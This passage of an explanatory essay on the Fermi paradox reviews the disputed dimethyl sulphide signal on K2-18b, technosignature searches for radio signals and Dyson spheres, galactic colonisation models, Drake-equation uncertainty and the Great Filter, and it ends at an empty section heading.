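Even if the signal is real, dimethyl sulphide (DMS) may not be the cause. Binet and colleagues searched for about 160 molecules, adding one at a time to the model. Ten passed the group's threshold in both original versions of the spectrum, and chloroethane did better than DMS. Only three passed in all five versions: DMS, chloroethane and diethyl sulphide. No molecule passed on all three similar planets in every version, which is hard to explain if their similar spectra have a common cause. In an earlier search of more than 650 molecules, the same group judged DMS the most likely explanation if the signal comes from the planet.

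Later studies haven't strengthened the case. Hu, Bello-Arufe and colleagues, including Madhusudhan, observed four more crossings in the near-infrared (*A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b*, 2025). They clearly detected methane and carbon dioxide, but the evidence for DMS stayed below three sigma, and below about two unless the model included an unusually strong haze. Fernández-Rodríguez, Morello and colleagues made 12 versions of the older near-infrared spectrum (*The Atmospheric Composition of Sub-Neptune K2-18b and Implications for its Formation*, 2025). Methane appeared in all of them, but the hint of DMS disappeared in the most complete models.

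### Could K2-18b make the gas without life?

Astronomers have found DMS in a comet and in interstellar gas, so it doesn't always come from organisms. Jordan, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes*, modelled two ways starlight could produce it from methane and hydrogen sulphide. The first, based on laboratory experiments with ultraviolet light, yields at most about one part per billion, about as much as in the air over algal blooms on Earth. The 2025 claim requires tens of parts per million, at least 10,000 times more. The second could produce observable amounts, but only if one reaction has a low enough energy barrier, which nobody has measured.

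Both routes also need gas to rise and sink slowly, and DMS production drops quickly once mixing exceeds a certain speed. In *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes*, Tsai, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) assume mixing ten times faster than that, which they consider broadly consistent with simulations of the planet's winds. If mixing is that fast, these two routes would be unlikely to produce a large amount of DMS, and a firm detection would be more interesting, though nobody has shown that the list of non-living routes is complete.

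Ordinary hydrocarbons may explain the spectrum without DMS. Jordan and colleagues find that ethane forms abundantly in their models and has some spectral features similar to those of DMS. But ethane didn't pass the threshold in any of the five versions that Binet and colleagues tested.

The planet's environment is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues conclude that the planet is rich in water, either in a thick envelope of gas or in an ocean under a thin atmosphere, while Tsai and colleagues favour a deep gas envelope without unusual amounts of water. Even with an ocean, organisms would have to release about 20 times as much sulphur gas as Earth's do for DMS to reach one part per million, according to an earlier model that Stevenson and colleagues cite.

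The claim therefore fails on the first two questions, and the answers to the other three don't make up for that. It should hardly change anyone's estimate of how common life is. More mid-infrared observations of planets crossing their stars would help most, but Binet and colleagues report that only one of their ten planets, TOI-270 d, has another planned.

### What finding nothing would show

Suppose a fraction $f$ of suitable planets have life and a telescope always detects it. The chance of finding none on $n$ planets is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest fraction that is still compatible with finding nothing, at 95% confidence:

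$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the telescope detects life on only a fraction $s$ of the planets that have it, each planet yields a detection with probability $sf$, and the limit rises to about $3/(ns)$. These are the exact limits:

| Planets examined, none with detected life | Life always detected | Detected half the time | Detected a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | No limit |
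| 25 | 11% | 23% | No limit |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |

NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory, which could launch in the 2040s, is meant to study about 25 potentially habitable planets by blocking each star's glare and analysing the light the planet reflects. If it finds no signs of life, the limit will depend heavily on $s$, which nobody can measure without other examples of life.

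Oxygen built up in Earth's atmosphere long after life began, so a telescope that could recognise life only by oxygen would have missed it for between a third and a half of the time life has existed here. A survey of atmospheres would also miss life in sealed oceans like Europa's, however common such life was.

Oxygen or methane alone would not be enough to claim a detection of life, according to *Wavelength Requirements for Life Detection via Reflected Light Spectroscopy of Rocky Exoplanets* (Cowing, 2026). For example, sunlight can build up oxygen on a lifeless planet by splitting water. The study recommends that the telescope cover wavelengths from 0.26 to 1.7 microns. The ultraviolet end would reveal ozone on planets with little oxygen, as Earth had in the middle of its history. The infrared end would reveal carbon gases that help distinguish living from non-living sources. The telescope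 would also need a signal 20 to 40 times as strong as the noise.

Even if a perfect search of 25 planets found no life, most of the uncertainty would remain. If one star in ten in the Milky Way had a suitable planet, an upper limit of 11% on the share of those planets with life would allow anywhere from no inhabited planets besides Earth to more than three billion in this galaxy. Finding nothing would be strong evidence against half of all suitable planets having life, but it would favour a rate of one in a trillion over one in 100 by only 1.3 to 1.

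One genuine detection would narrow the range much more. If fewer than about one suitable planet in 500 had life, the chance of finding any among 25 would be below 5%. A detection would count strongly against rates of one living planet per galaxy or per observable universe, which the chemistry still allows. However, an apparent detection could be a false alarm. If just 1% of lifeless planets looked like living ones, a survey of 25 lifeless planets would have a 22% chance of at least one false detection.

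## Searches for technology and the absence of visitors

A survey of 25 planets for signs of life can cover only planets around nearby stars. Technology could be detectable from much farther away, and a civilisation that travelled could have come here. The Fermi observation covers two facts. Astronomers have detected no signals or structures from another civilisation, and no other civilisation has settled Earth. How much we can infer from the lack of detections depends on how thoroughly people have looked. The absence of settlers takes hardly any searching to establish, but it is evidence only about civilisations that travel between stars.

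### Radio and laser signals

A technosignature is a measurable feature that technology would produce, such as a radio signal or waste heat. Most radio searches look for signals in a very narrow band of frequencies, because no known natural source emits signals that narrow. Astronomers rate a transmitter by the power it would need to produce the same signal at the receiver if it radiated equally in all directions. The planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico used about a million watts, but its dish focused that power into a narrow beam, giving it a rating of roughly $10^{13}$ watts within the beam.

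Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, estimated what fraction of the possible radio search astronomers had completed. They considered transmitters at least as strong as the Arecibo beam, anywhere within about 33,000 light-years, with a wide range of frequencies, bandwidths and repetition times. The major searches together had covered about $6 \times 10^{-18}$ of the possible combinations. If the whole search were Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, roughly what a large hot tub holds. An earlier estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues, cited in *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), ranges from 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether transmitters last 100 years or 3 billion.

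These fractions measure how much of the search space has been covered, not the chance that the searches would have found a signal. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that the calculation does not indicate which combinations are likely, so a large part of the unsearched space may have almost no chance of containing a signal. If most civilisations transmitted constantly at a few obvious frequencies, the searches so far would have had a much better chance of finding one than the hot tub comparison suggests.

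Breakthrough Listen, a large privately funded project, has found no narrowband transmitter comparable to the Arecibo beam among 1,327 nearby targets. It would have missed weaker ones. Wright and colleagues calculate that an earlier stage of the project could not have ruled out a network of million-watt transmitters spaced only about a light-year apart and radiating in all directions.

Narrowband searches would also miss signals spread over a wide band, as many modern human transmissions are. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for unexplained broadband emission from stars within 326 light-years. Fifty-one of the stars closely matched the position of a radio source. Fifty were known natural emitters, and the remaining source was not at its star. Among apparently single stars hotter than red dwarfs, fewer than about one in 6,700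 has a steady transmitter stronger than a billion watts per hertz. Earth's combined radio leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, or 2.5 million times weaker, so the survey would not have detected a copy of Earth around any of these stars.

Distance makes detection harder still, because a signal fades with the square of the distance. The low-frequency sky search in *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) could have detected a transmitter of $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ watts at 33 light-years, but at 3,300 light-years the transmitter would have had to be 10,000 times stronger.

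A search can also miss a transmitter that is off at the time. Astronomers have never detected the 1977 "Wow!" signal again, and it may have been spurious or may have come from a transmitter that is rarely on. *SETI@home* (2025) describes a project that used volunteers' computers to analyse radio data. The project began checking its best candidates with China's FAST telescope in 2022 and had re-observed 80 by the time of the paper.

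Optical searches look for brief laser flashes or unnaturally sharp lines in starlight. They have covered thousands of stars but would miss any laser that wasn't pointing at Earth during the observation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists other possible carriers of signals, including neutrinos, gravitational waves and solid objects inscribed with messages, and adds that the list may be incomplete.

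A signal can also reach Earth without anyone noticing it. In *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI*, Civiletti (2025) calculates a 99% chance that at least one signal is passing Earth now if one signalling civilisation arises in the Milky Way each year and transmits for about 630 years. But the model counts every passing signal as a detection.

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, set a maximum detection distance instead. In their main example, a fifth of stars have a habitable planet and civilisations signal for 1,000 years on average. The chance of a detection during 65 years of listening is 23% if signals are detectable from 500 light-years away. If other civilisations only leak signals as Earth does, which limits detection to under 10 light-years, the chance is below 0.1%.

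### Waste heat

A civilisation that uses a lot of energy gives off heat, whether or not it wants to communicate. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for the infrared glow of structures that surround a star and absorb its light, now called Dyson spheres.

The largest search of this kind, G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies), examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. At most about three in 100,000 similar galaxies could contain such a civilisation, by the formula for empty searches. Wright and colleagues consider this a weak limit, because 85% is close to the most that any technology could capture. A civilisation could have settled every star in one of these galaxies and still be consistent with the result if it used only a tenth of the light.

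Project Hephaistos searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years for partial Dyson spheres. In 2024 it reported seven candidates, labelled A to G, all of them red dwarfs that seemed to give off 7% to 17% of their energy as excess infrared. Three more, H to J, followed. The infrared data came from the WISE space telescope, whose images blur together objects up to 6 or 12 arcseconds apart, depending on the wavelength. Infrared light from a dusty galaxy far behind a star could therefore look like heat from the star.

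Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined candidates D and E with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope. They found a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star and no sign that either star had excess heat of its own. Radio observations had already traced candidate G's excess heat to a galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found strong signs of a background source near B and C and suggestive signs near A. The evidence on H and J was ambiguous, and F and I showed no obvious contamination. But the same check had found nothing clear against D and E, so passing it is only weak evidence that F and I are uncontaminated.

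The project had expected few such coincidences. It estimated that about 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, and applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gives about two cases. But a background galaxy can itself be the reason WISE detected a star at those wavelengths. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, because other checks would have removed many of these galaxies. They still think faint dusty galaxies could well explain all seven original candidates.

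If every candidate is ruled out, fewer than about one in a million of these stars has a structure that the search would reliably catch. The search could still have missed structures that block only a small part of a star's light. Crawford also cites work suggesting that Dyson spheres could break up fairly soon after maintenance stops, so a search might not find abandoned ones.

### Hart's and Tipler's arguments

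Michael Hart's 1975 argument starts from what he called "Fact A", that there are no aliens on Earth now. A civilisation whose settlements kept founding new ones could reach every star in the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Since no aliens are here, Hart concluded that no other civilisation exists in the galaxy.

In 1980 Frank Tipler added self-replicating robots to the argument. A probe could build copies of itself from local rock, so its makers would not have to travel themselves. If every probe made two copies and then stopped working, 38 generations would produce nearly one for each of the Milky Way's 300 billion stars. On this argument, a civilisation needs to launch only one such probe, so the absence of probes suggests that nobody has ever done so.

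According to Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, the paradox assumes that other technological civilisations exist in the galaxy and that ours is typical, so it is neither the first nor the most advanced. It also assumes that travel between stars is not too difficult for civilisations slightly more advanced than ours, and that some of them have started to settle the galaxy. These assumptions imply that visitors should have reached us by now. If none have, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

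The travel times, at least, are easy to check. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, and as *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) notes, a civilisation could cross it in small steps. Suppose settlers travel a distance $d$ at speed $v$, and each settlement then needs a pause of $p$ years before it can launch ships of its own. Crossing a galaxy of width $D$ takes

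$$T = \frac{D}{v} + \frac{D}{d}\,p$$

With steps of 10 light-years, there are 10,000 pauses:

| Ship speed | Travel time per step | Crossing time with 500-year pauses | Crossing time with 5,000-year pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 100 years | 6 million years | 51 million years |
| 1% of light speed | 1,000 years | 15 million years | 60 million years |
| Voyager 1, about 17 km per second | 180,000 years | 1.8 billion years | 1.8 billion years |

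The galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old, so even ships as slow as Voyager would have had time to travel between the stars, if anything on board could still work after 180,000 years. Crawford adds that rocky planets in the Milky Way are on average about 2.5 billion years older than Earth. If technology usually takes as long to appear as it did here, a typical civilisation would have had a head start of about 2.5 billion years on ours.

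The number of ships matters more than their speed. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) calculate that one ship wandering at random at a tenth of light speed would need 100 billion years to visit a tenth of the galaxy's stars. The argument from the absence of visitors therefore works only if settlements or probes multiply.

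### How a settled galaxy could leave Earth alone

Hart also assumed that any arrival would lead to permanent settlement. Wright and colleagues object that humans don't behave this way on Earth, where aircraft can reach almost anywhere within days but most places show no obvious sign of people. The claim that the solar system contains no alien machines is quite uncertain, because hardly anyone has looked for them. Crawford recommends such a search because it could find objects left at any time in the past 4.5 billion years, whereas a radio search works only if a signal arrives while someone is listening.

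Settlement may also be patchy. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) models a galaxy in which only some planets suit settlers and settlements eventually die out. The share of settled planets then reaches a steady level, and in some versions of the model Earth could go unvisited in an otherwise settled galaxy.

A simpler model shows what this takes. Suppose a settlement lasts $T_s$ years on average and would found a new one every $\tau$ years if all the planets around it were empty. As planets fill up, more ships find their target taken, and the settled share levels off at

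$$X = 1 - \frac{\tau}{T_s}$$

With $T_s$ at 10,000 years and $\tau$ at 9,000 years, only 10% of suitable planets have settlers at any time, so it would be no surprise to find Earth empty today. But if ships choose their targets at random, settlers reach any given empty planet about once every 90,000 years. Earth would be very unlikely to stay empty for a million years, let alone for its whole history. Explaining why we see no sign of settlers therefore requires something more, such as there being few suitable planets near the Sun, or visits so long ago that no traces remain.

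Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, simulates civilisations that expand at a steady speed until they die out along with all their colonies. The volume a civilisation can fill grows with the cube of its lifetime until it reaches the edges of the galaxy's disc. If one new habitable planet appears every ten years, and each eventually produces a civilisation that lasts 10,000 years, there would be 1,000 civilisations at a time. Expanding at a tenth of light speed, they would fill only about 6% of the galaxy. If they lasted 100,000 years, there would be 10,000 at a time, and about 50 would be enough to fill more than half the galaxy.

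The argument's weak point is its assumption that all the colonies die with the civilisation that founded them. Settlements light-years apart would be hard to destroy together, so a civilisation that had spread might last much longer than one that stayed at home.

### The 5,000-year limit

Rahvar and Rouhani use the silence to limit how long civilisations last. They assume that the Milky Way has a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for 5 billion years, and that every one of them produces a technological civilisation once. If civilisations last $L$ years, the number existing at a time is

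$$N = 10^6 \times \frac{L}{5 \times 10^9} = \frac{L}{5{,}000}$$

If ours is the only civilization now, $N$ should be no more than about 1, so the typical lifetime is at most about 5,000 years.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every suitable planet produces a civilisation. If one in 1,000 did, the limit would be 5 million years. Rahvar and Rouhani also accept that, even on their optimistic assumptions, lifetimes of up to about 100,000 years are consistent with the silence, because several civilisations could exist at once and die out before they found each other.

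Some researchers think the lack of radio signals makes it harder to argue that technological civilizations last longer than 5,000 years, since anything broadcast across the galaxy in the past 100,000 years could be reaching Earth by now. But the surveys could have missed nearly all such broadcasts, so the 5,000-year figure is a poor guide to humanity's own prospects.

### Must the cause hold for nearly every civilisation?

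Suppose $n$ civilisations have arisen in the Milky Way, and each has an independent chance $q$ of spreading across it. As with empty searches, the chance that none has done so is $(1-q)^n$. With ten civilisations, this chance stays above 5% as long as $q$ is below about 26%. With two million, as in the first Drake calculation, $q$ has to be below about 1.5 in a million. So if civilisations are common, accidents or choices can explain the absence of visitors only if they prevent almost every civilisation from spreading.

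Self-destruction is a good explanation for the lack of signals, because a short average lifetime would make signals rare even if a few civilisations survived. To explain the lack of settlers, self-destruction would have to end nearly every civilisation before it had established several self-sufficient settlements. Wars and engineered diseases might end most civilisations, but it is hard to see why they would end all but one or two in a million.

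To explain the absence of visitors, a lack of interest in expansion would also have to apply to nearly every civilisation, and to every group within it that could launch a ship, for as long as that civilisation existed. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests instead that civilisations that grow exponentially may exhaust their resources and collapse, leaving only those that grow slowly or not at all. That could apply very widely, but it mainly rules out fast growth. Settlers travelling at 1% of light speed and pausing for 5,000 years between journeys would still cross the galaxy in 60 million years.

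A physical obstacle could keep millions of civilisations at home without any coordination. The same limit would apply to all of them, so their chances of staying home would no longer be independent. It would have to prevent robots as well as living crews from surviving a journey between stars and then building what they needed. Nobody has shown that such a limit exists.

Explanations in which civilisations hide from us usually require them to agree to do so. In 1973, John Ball proposed the "zoo hypothesis", in which advanced civilisations know about Earth and deliberately leave it alone. Crawford considers this the most plausible way to reconcile many civilisations with an untouched Earth, but he doubts that they would all follow the same rule and concludes that civilisations have probably been rare.

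Searching the Moon's soil may be a way to test for hidden civilisations. Any spacefaring civilisation would produce debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks out between the stars. Even a civilisation that watched us while carefully hiding might be unable to stop some from landing on the Moon, where we could find them as tiny grains of unusual alloys.

Quiet expansion requires only one civilisation, the first to spread through the galaxy. It could avoid visible engineering, let life evolve on the planets it controlled, and step in only when a potential rival appeared. Its motive might be to study younger civilisations or to avoid attracting enemies. It would also have to restrain its own breakaway groups, possibly for billions of years. We can't rule this out, but we would expect to see almost the same things in an empty galaxy, so nothing we have observed supports it.

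If life, complex cells or intelligence almost never arises, there are few civilisations to explain, and they need not have anything in common. Rarity can also combine with other causes. If only 100 civilisations had ever arisen in our galaxy and each had a 97% chance of failing to spread, there would be about a 5% chance that none had spread. This makes rarity at some earlier step the simplest explanation of why nobody has settled Earth, although the silence does not show which step is rare.

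### Expanders, signallers and animals

The absence of settlers on Earth puts the tightest limit on the number of expanding civilisations. If the expected number in the Milky Way with time to reach Earth were more than three, the chance that none had arrived would be below 5%. The limit may be weaker than it looks, since people could not have evolved on a planet that settlers had already taken over.

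Civilisations that signal for a while but never travel are much harder to rule out. If 1,000 of them were spread evenly through the galaxy, they would be about 3,100 light-years apart, by the formula Prantzos uses. Breakthrough Listen could detect a transmitter at that distance only if it were more than 350 times as strong as the weakest one detectable at 160 light-years, and only if astronomers were observing the right star at the right frequency.

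The lack of detected signals is almost no evidence against sentient life without technology, because a galaxy with a million worlds that had animals but no radio would look the same to us as one where only Earth had animals. The absence of settlers is hard to reconcile only with there being many sentient worlds that each had a high chance of producing a civilisation that expands. A million sentient worlds would still fit that absence if each had less than about a three-in-a-million chance of producing a civilisation that spread far enough to reach us.

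## Putting numbers on the uncertainty: probability models and expert surveys

If some early step almost never happens, that would explain why nobody has settled Earth. People usually estimate how likely an empty galaxy was, before considering what we've observed, by multiplying their best guesses for the factors in the Drake equation. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this makes an empty galaxy seem far less likely than it should, because it treats each guess as if we knew it was correct.

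### How averages can hide an empty galaxy

They illustrate this with a made-up example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Each averages 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it had none would be about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

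If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the nine numbers, and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time. This happens because several factors are sometimes small in the same draw. If three of the nine are 0.02 and the rest are 0.1, the expected number of civilisations falls from 100 to 0.8. The average over all the draws is still 100, but a few draws with very many civilisations pull it up, and half of the draws give an expected number below about nine.

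The 21% is a degree of belief about one galaxy, whose factors have fixed but unknown values. It doesn't mean that a fifth of all galaxies are empty. An empty galaxy would be less surprising given this figure, but it would still need a scientific explanation, because the figure doesn't show which factor is small.

### The full model

For the real Drake equation, the team first drew each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates. The median result was 100 civilisations in the Milky Way, but 30% of the results were below 1, and 10% were low enough for humanity to be alone in the observable universe.

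Sandberg and colleagues think the published estimates are overconfident, so they also chose their own ranges:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| New stars per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Origins of life per habitable planet | Median of 1, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude |
| Fraction of living planets that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
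| Fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Every order of magnitude within a range is equally likely, except for the rate at which life originates, whose order of magnitude follows a bell curve. That rate has a 68% chance of being between $10^{-50}$ and $10^{50}$ origins over a planet's habitable lifetime. Any rate well above 1 means that life starts on almost every habitable planet. There is therefore about a 50% chance that life starts on most habitable planets, and a one-in-three chance that it starts less than once per $10^{22}$ planets.

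The mean number of civilisations in the Milky Way in this model is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that the expected number is below 1, which the team treats as being alone in the galaxy, and a 38% chance that it is below $10^{-10}$, which they treat as being alone in the observable universe. The affectable universe has about a twentieth as many galaxies, but the model's distribution is so wide that the chance of being alone there is only about one percentage point higher than in the observable universe.

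### Updating on the silence

These are the chances before taking the Fermi observation into account. How much they rise depends on which observation one uses:

| Observation | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe | Median fraction of habitable planets with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% | 3 in a million |
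| No galaxy-wide energy use in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | $4 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| No settlers have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | $3 \times 10^{-38}$ |

The low ends of the two ranges, 53% and 39%, come from searches of nearby stars, and the high ends, 99.6% and 85%, come from the absence of settlers. The row on energy use assumes a 50% chance that such engineering is possible and, if it is, a 1% chance that any given civilisation achieves it.

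The medians in the last column make the searches seem more informative than they are. They fall between a large group of values near 1 and a long tail of tiny ones, so a small shift in probability can change them a lot.

The highest figures also assume that at least some civilisations in a populated galaxy would have spread and stayed. If there is a 50% chance that something prevents all of them from doing so, or that we would fail to notice, seeing no settlers raises the two probabilities only to about 67% and 53%. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that such an obstacle exists, but a 50% chance of one is enough to make seeing no settlers much weaker evidence.

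### How wide should the range for life be?

The 38% depends entirely on the range for the origin of life. If life started on every habitable planet and all the other factors took their lowest values, the expected number of civilisations in the Milky Way would be $10^{-5}$, far above $10^{-10}$. If the other factors took their most optimistic published values and only the origin of life were uncertain, the chance of being alone in the observable universe would still be 32%.

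Sandberg and colleagues give three reasons for such a wide range. The time available for life to start could vary by a factor of 1,000, depending on whether life needs a brief geological episode to start. The amount of suitable material could vary by 20 orders of magnitude or more. The rate at which life starts in a given volume is even more uncertain, because random assembly becomes exponentially harder as the required molecule gets longer.

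For the last point, they compare the origin of life to protein folding. A medium-sized protein that tried shapes at random would need more than $10^{200}$ times the age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured ones that fold easily. The team replies that nothing comparable is known to have guided chemistry before evolution began. That is true, but the example also shows how badly a random-search estimate can fail when researchers don't know the mechanism.

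A simple test is to keep the rest of the model and narrow the range. The first row gives the team's own results, and the others are approximate:

| Standard deviation for the origin of life, in orders of magnitude | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52% | 38% |
| 20 | 48% | 25% |
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
| 5 | 31% | 1% |

The figure for the Milky Way is fairly robust, but the one for the observable universe is not. The chemistry supports a standard deviation of at least 10, and probably more. In Totani's RNA model, one modest assumption about how long RNA lasts on clay changed the rate by 24 orders of magnitude.

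The 38% also depends on the centre of the distribution, which the team set at one origin per planet, a high value that makes an empty universe less likely. Moving the centre up by ten orders of magnitude would lower the 38% to about 31%, and moving it down by the same amount would raise it to about 46%.

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, give a different reason to expect extreme values. In an example they borrow from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, someone drops an unknown chemical into many beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, since it would be a coincidence if the small differences between beakers were enough to decide the outcome. Similarly, life may arise on nearly all similar planets or almost none. This argument supports the two-peaked shape of Sandberg and colleagues' distribution, but can't be used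 to decide how much probability belongs in each peak.

Kipping and Lewis apply the same reasoning to technological civilisations. If $b$ is the rate at which they appear at an empty site divided by the rate at which existing ones die out, the share of sites they occupy settles at

$$F = \frac{b}{1 + b}$$

For $F$ to be between 1% and 99%, $b$ must lie within a range of about four orders of magnitude, but it could lie almost anywhere outside that range. Since the galaxy doesn't look full, Kipping and Lewis conclude that anyone hoping for a successful search is counting on $b$ falling within that narrow range. The argument is weaker when the question is only whether other civilisations exist somewhere, because the Milky Way would have about 300 even if only one star in a billion had one.

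### Life's early start and the prior

The main argument for a narrower range is that life started early on Earth. In 2002, Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis used this early start to conclude that life probably starts on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. If the fraction were between 1% and 100%, with every order of magnitude equally likely, the model's probability that humanity is alone would fall to about 20% for the Milky Way and to zero for the observable universe.

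Lineweaver and Davis began by assuming that the fraction of planets where life starts was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before any evidence is considered, this gives only a 0.1% chance that life starts on fewer than one planet in 1,000. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, calls this prior overconfident and recommends one that also leaves the order of magnitude open.

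*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) proposes a wider prior than Sandberg and colleagues'. It spreads belief evenly over the order of magnitude of the number of zeros after the decimal point, so a probability with 10 to 100 zeros is about as likely as one with 100 to 1,000. Applied to the origin of life, this gives only a 15% chance that life has arisen on any other planet in the universe. Few people would want to rely on such an abstract prior, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

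Sandberg and colleagues' model can incorporate the newer timing evidence. If Kipping's odds in favour of life starting quickly are 3 to 1, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls from 38% to roughly 19%, before accounting for our failure to detect other civilizations. At 13 to 1, it falls to about 5%. The chance that we are alone in the Milky Way is 31% at 3 to 1 and 16% at 13 to 1. A secure early date for life would therefore considerably weaken the model's most striking result, though these odds also depend on assumptions.

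Our own existence does little to rule out the lowest estimates. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, consider $n$ sites where observers could arise, each with probability $p$. At least one site is almost certain to have observers whenever $p$ is well above $1/n$, so our existence is evidence only against values of $p$ so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. If the observable universe were all there is, that would exclude much of the long tail in Sandberg and colleagues' model, but if the whole universe has $10^{100}$ stars, it would exclude almost none of it.

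Civilisations may be rare even if life starts easily. The model allows at most a factor of 1,000 for the difficulty of intelligence, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that complex cells and intelligence could each be far harder than that. Because of this limit, life can't be common in the model unless at least 1,000 civilisations have arisen in the Milky Way over ten billion years. The absence of settlers therefore lowers the model's estimate for life drastically, because no other factor can fall far enough to explain it.

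If a model placed some of its uncertainty in later steps instead of in the origin of life, the chance that we are the only civilisation could stay about as high, while microbes became much more likely. Sentient life could be common too if the hardest step comes after animals, since the 52% and 38% estimates concern only detectable civilisations.

### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, treats the absence of alien settlers as a warning about humanity's future. He lists nine stages from a suitable star system to a "colonization explosion", with present-day humanity at the eighth. The Great Filter is whatever makes completing this path so unlikely. Biologists have plausible accounts of how each past step could happen fairly easily, and technological optimists have plausible accounts of how our descendants could reach the stars. If all these accounts were right, somebody should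 have settled this region of space already, so Hanson concludes that at least one is wrong.

The filter could be a series of unlikely steps rather than a single near-impossible one. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) point out in *The Great Filter* that eleven steps with a 1% chance each would give a combined chance of $10^{-22}$, or about one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

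Humanity may already have passed the improbable steps by luck, but if they are still ahead, we will probably fail as well. Hanson therefore argues that the easier the past steps were, the worse our prospects are, and that evidence of a filter ahead would justify more caution, such as building refuges that could survive a global disaster. In *Where are they?* (Bostrom, 2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes for this reason that we find no life on Mars. Microbes that had arisen there independently would suggest that the origin of life is not the filter, leaving fewer past steps that could be.

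How much the silence should lower our hopes of expanding into space depends on what we already believe about the past. Suppose there is a 1% chance that almost no civilisation survives long enough to expand, and a separate 40% chance that the steps before civilisation are so hard that nobody else would have got this far. Either would explain the silence. The silence then raises the chance of an obstacle ahead of us from 1% to only 2.5%, because a hard past was already a good explanation. If the chance of a hard past had been just 1%, the silence would have raised the chance of an obstacle ahead to 50%.

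In the first case, suppose a discovery on Mars cut the chance that a hard step lies in our past from 40% to 20%, leaving complex cells and intelligence as possible barriers. The chance of an obstacle ahead would rise to about 5%. This is bad news, but much less so than Bostrom's argument might suggest. Finding complex animals would be worse, because it would remove more of the possible barriers in our past.

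Sandberg and colleagues make the same point with their full model. Evidence that civilisations are rare mostly lowers estimates for the factors we know least about. Searches of nearby stars lowered the median estimate of how long a civilisation lasts by at most about half, but lowered the median estimate of how often life arises by a factor of up to 200,000. They conclude that the silence is very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

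This reply is persuasive, but the model doesn't fully test it. In the version based on the absence of settlers, the chance of seeing nobody depends on how many civilisations arise and not on how long they last, so the estimated lifetime could hardly have changed. The model also has no separate factor for the chance that a civilisation expands. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable were radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about past steps covered less than seven orders of magnitude.

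Vilhelm Verendel and Olle Häggström raised a different problem with Hanson's and Bostrom's inference, which can fail if the chances of past and future steps are linked. For example, one planet in $10^{22}$ might reach our stage and half of those civilisations expand, or one in $10^{30}$ might reach it and only one in 100 expand. Both possibilities are consistent with the silence. Evidence that the early steps are easier would favour the first, which also offers humanity better prospects. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible links, life spreading between planets and bursts of radiation that affect many planets at once, and found that they made only a modest difference.

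The self-indication assumption, a rule that favours hypotheses with more observers like us, would also give more weight to a filter ahead of us. Observations could eventually help show where the filter lies. Wilman and colleagues expect signs of life to be common and signs of technology to be rare if it lies just beyond our present stage.

### What astrobiologists believe

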